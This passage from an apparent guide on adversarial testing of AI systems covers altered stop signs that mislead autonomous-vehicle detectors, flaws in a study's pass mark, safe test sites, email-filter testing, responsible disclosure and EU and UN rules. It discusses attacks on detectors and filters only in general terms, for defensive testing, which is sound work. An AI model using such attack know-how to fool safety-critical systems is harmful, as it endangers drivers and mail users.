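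Their pass mark is a good model because it depends on what the car has to do. The detectors had to be confident that they saw a stop sign before the car came within its stopping distance, and to stay confident afterwards. For a speed of $s$ km/h, a reaction time of $r$ seconds and a friction coefficient of $f$, the study calculates the stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}.$$

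At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Every simulated run, including those with rain, used the dry-road distance. A detector that first recognised the sign at 30 metres would therefore pass, although on the wet road the car would need another 21 metres to stop.

The pass mark also applied to the five detectors' average confidence, which had to reach 0.75. If four detectors are 95% confident and the fifth detects nothing, the average is 0.76 and the scenario passes. This may be acceptable in a study of detectors in general, but a carmaker should apply the mark to its own system's output, preferably the braking. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, used the same simulator to show that an altered stop sign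 could delay automatic braking.

Some published targets are almost impossible to verify. Carlton and Eshete want tests to show that an autonomous vehicle performs more than ten times better than a human driver. If people misread one sign in 1,000, the vehicle may misread at most one in 10,000. To show this, a team must test it on about 30,000 independent signs without an error. The team can collect that many ordinary signs from normal driving, but not that many altered ones.

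Shared test material would help smaller teams. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is building a public dataset and a testbed with difficult and adversarial road conditions, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Vision*. The project is still drafting its guidelines.

### Safe test sites and disclosure

The team should test altered signs on a closed track or private road, never on a public road where other drivers and their cars will see them. Each test needs a driver ready to brake and someone to count the signs and remove them afterwards. The team should begin at low speed and check what the car displays before letting it react. It also has to clear the car's memory between runs.

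Email tests need similar limits. The team should send messages only to accounts it controls, with harmless links and inert attachments. Sending them through another company's mail service could damage that company's reputation with other filters, so the team should get its agreement first. The collection of successful messages is dangerous because it contains tested ways past the filter, so only people who need it should have access.

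If the weakness is in another company's product, the testers should tell that company before anyone else. A useful report includes the product version, the conditions, the unaltered controls, and the number of attempts and successful attacks. "The camera misread the sign in 25 of 43 runs" helps an engineer more than a video of one dramatic failure. The two sides can then agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair.

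Reporting a weakness to the manufacturer doesn't always lead to a repair, as McAfee found with older Teslas. When it doesn't, testers have to weigh the owners' interest in knowing the risk against the danger of helping an attacker. Publishing the type of weakness and the attack's success rate, but not the working pattern, is often a reasonable compromise. MITRE collects reports of attacks on AI systems and has been working on ways to protect or anonymise them, so that other teams can learn from a case without identifying the victim.

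### What European and UN rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including, where appropriate, through measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no test suite, so a provider has to justify its own pass mark.

Article 15 doesn't cover an ordinary spam filter, which isn't among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Cars come under separate EU legislation on vehicle approval, and most of the Act's requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly to AI systems in that area. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain technical rules for vehicles. A carmaker therefore can't rely on Article 15 as its test standard, although vehicle law may impose similar duties.

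Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Article 15 duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Anyone planning around them should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

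UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, applies directly to carmakers. It covers cars, vans, lorries and buses, as well as trailers with electronic control units. In the EU it has been compulsory for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for new vehicles generally since July 2024. The United States doesn't take part in the UN agreement behind the regulation, so cars sold only there don't need approval under it.

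Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from its suppliers. To get a vehicle type approved, it must assess the risks for that type and test whether its protections work. It must then monitor for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. A suite of regression tests would fit well into this work, though the regulation doesn't require one.

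It is less clear whether the duty to test extends to a sticker on a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker doesn't touch any of the car's components. But the regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. An altered sign also feeds false information to a working sensor, so a cautious manufacturer would include it in the risk assessment.
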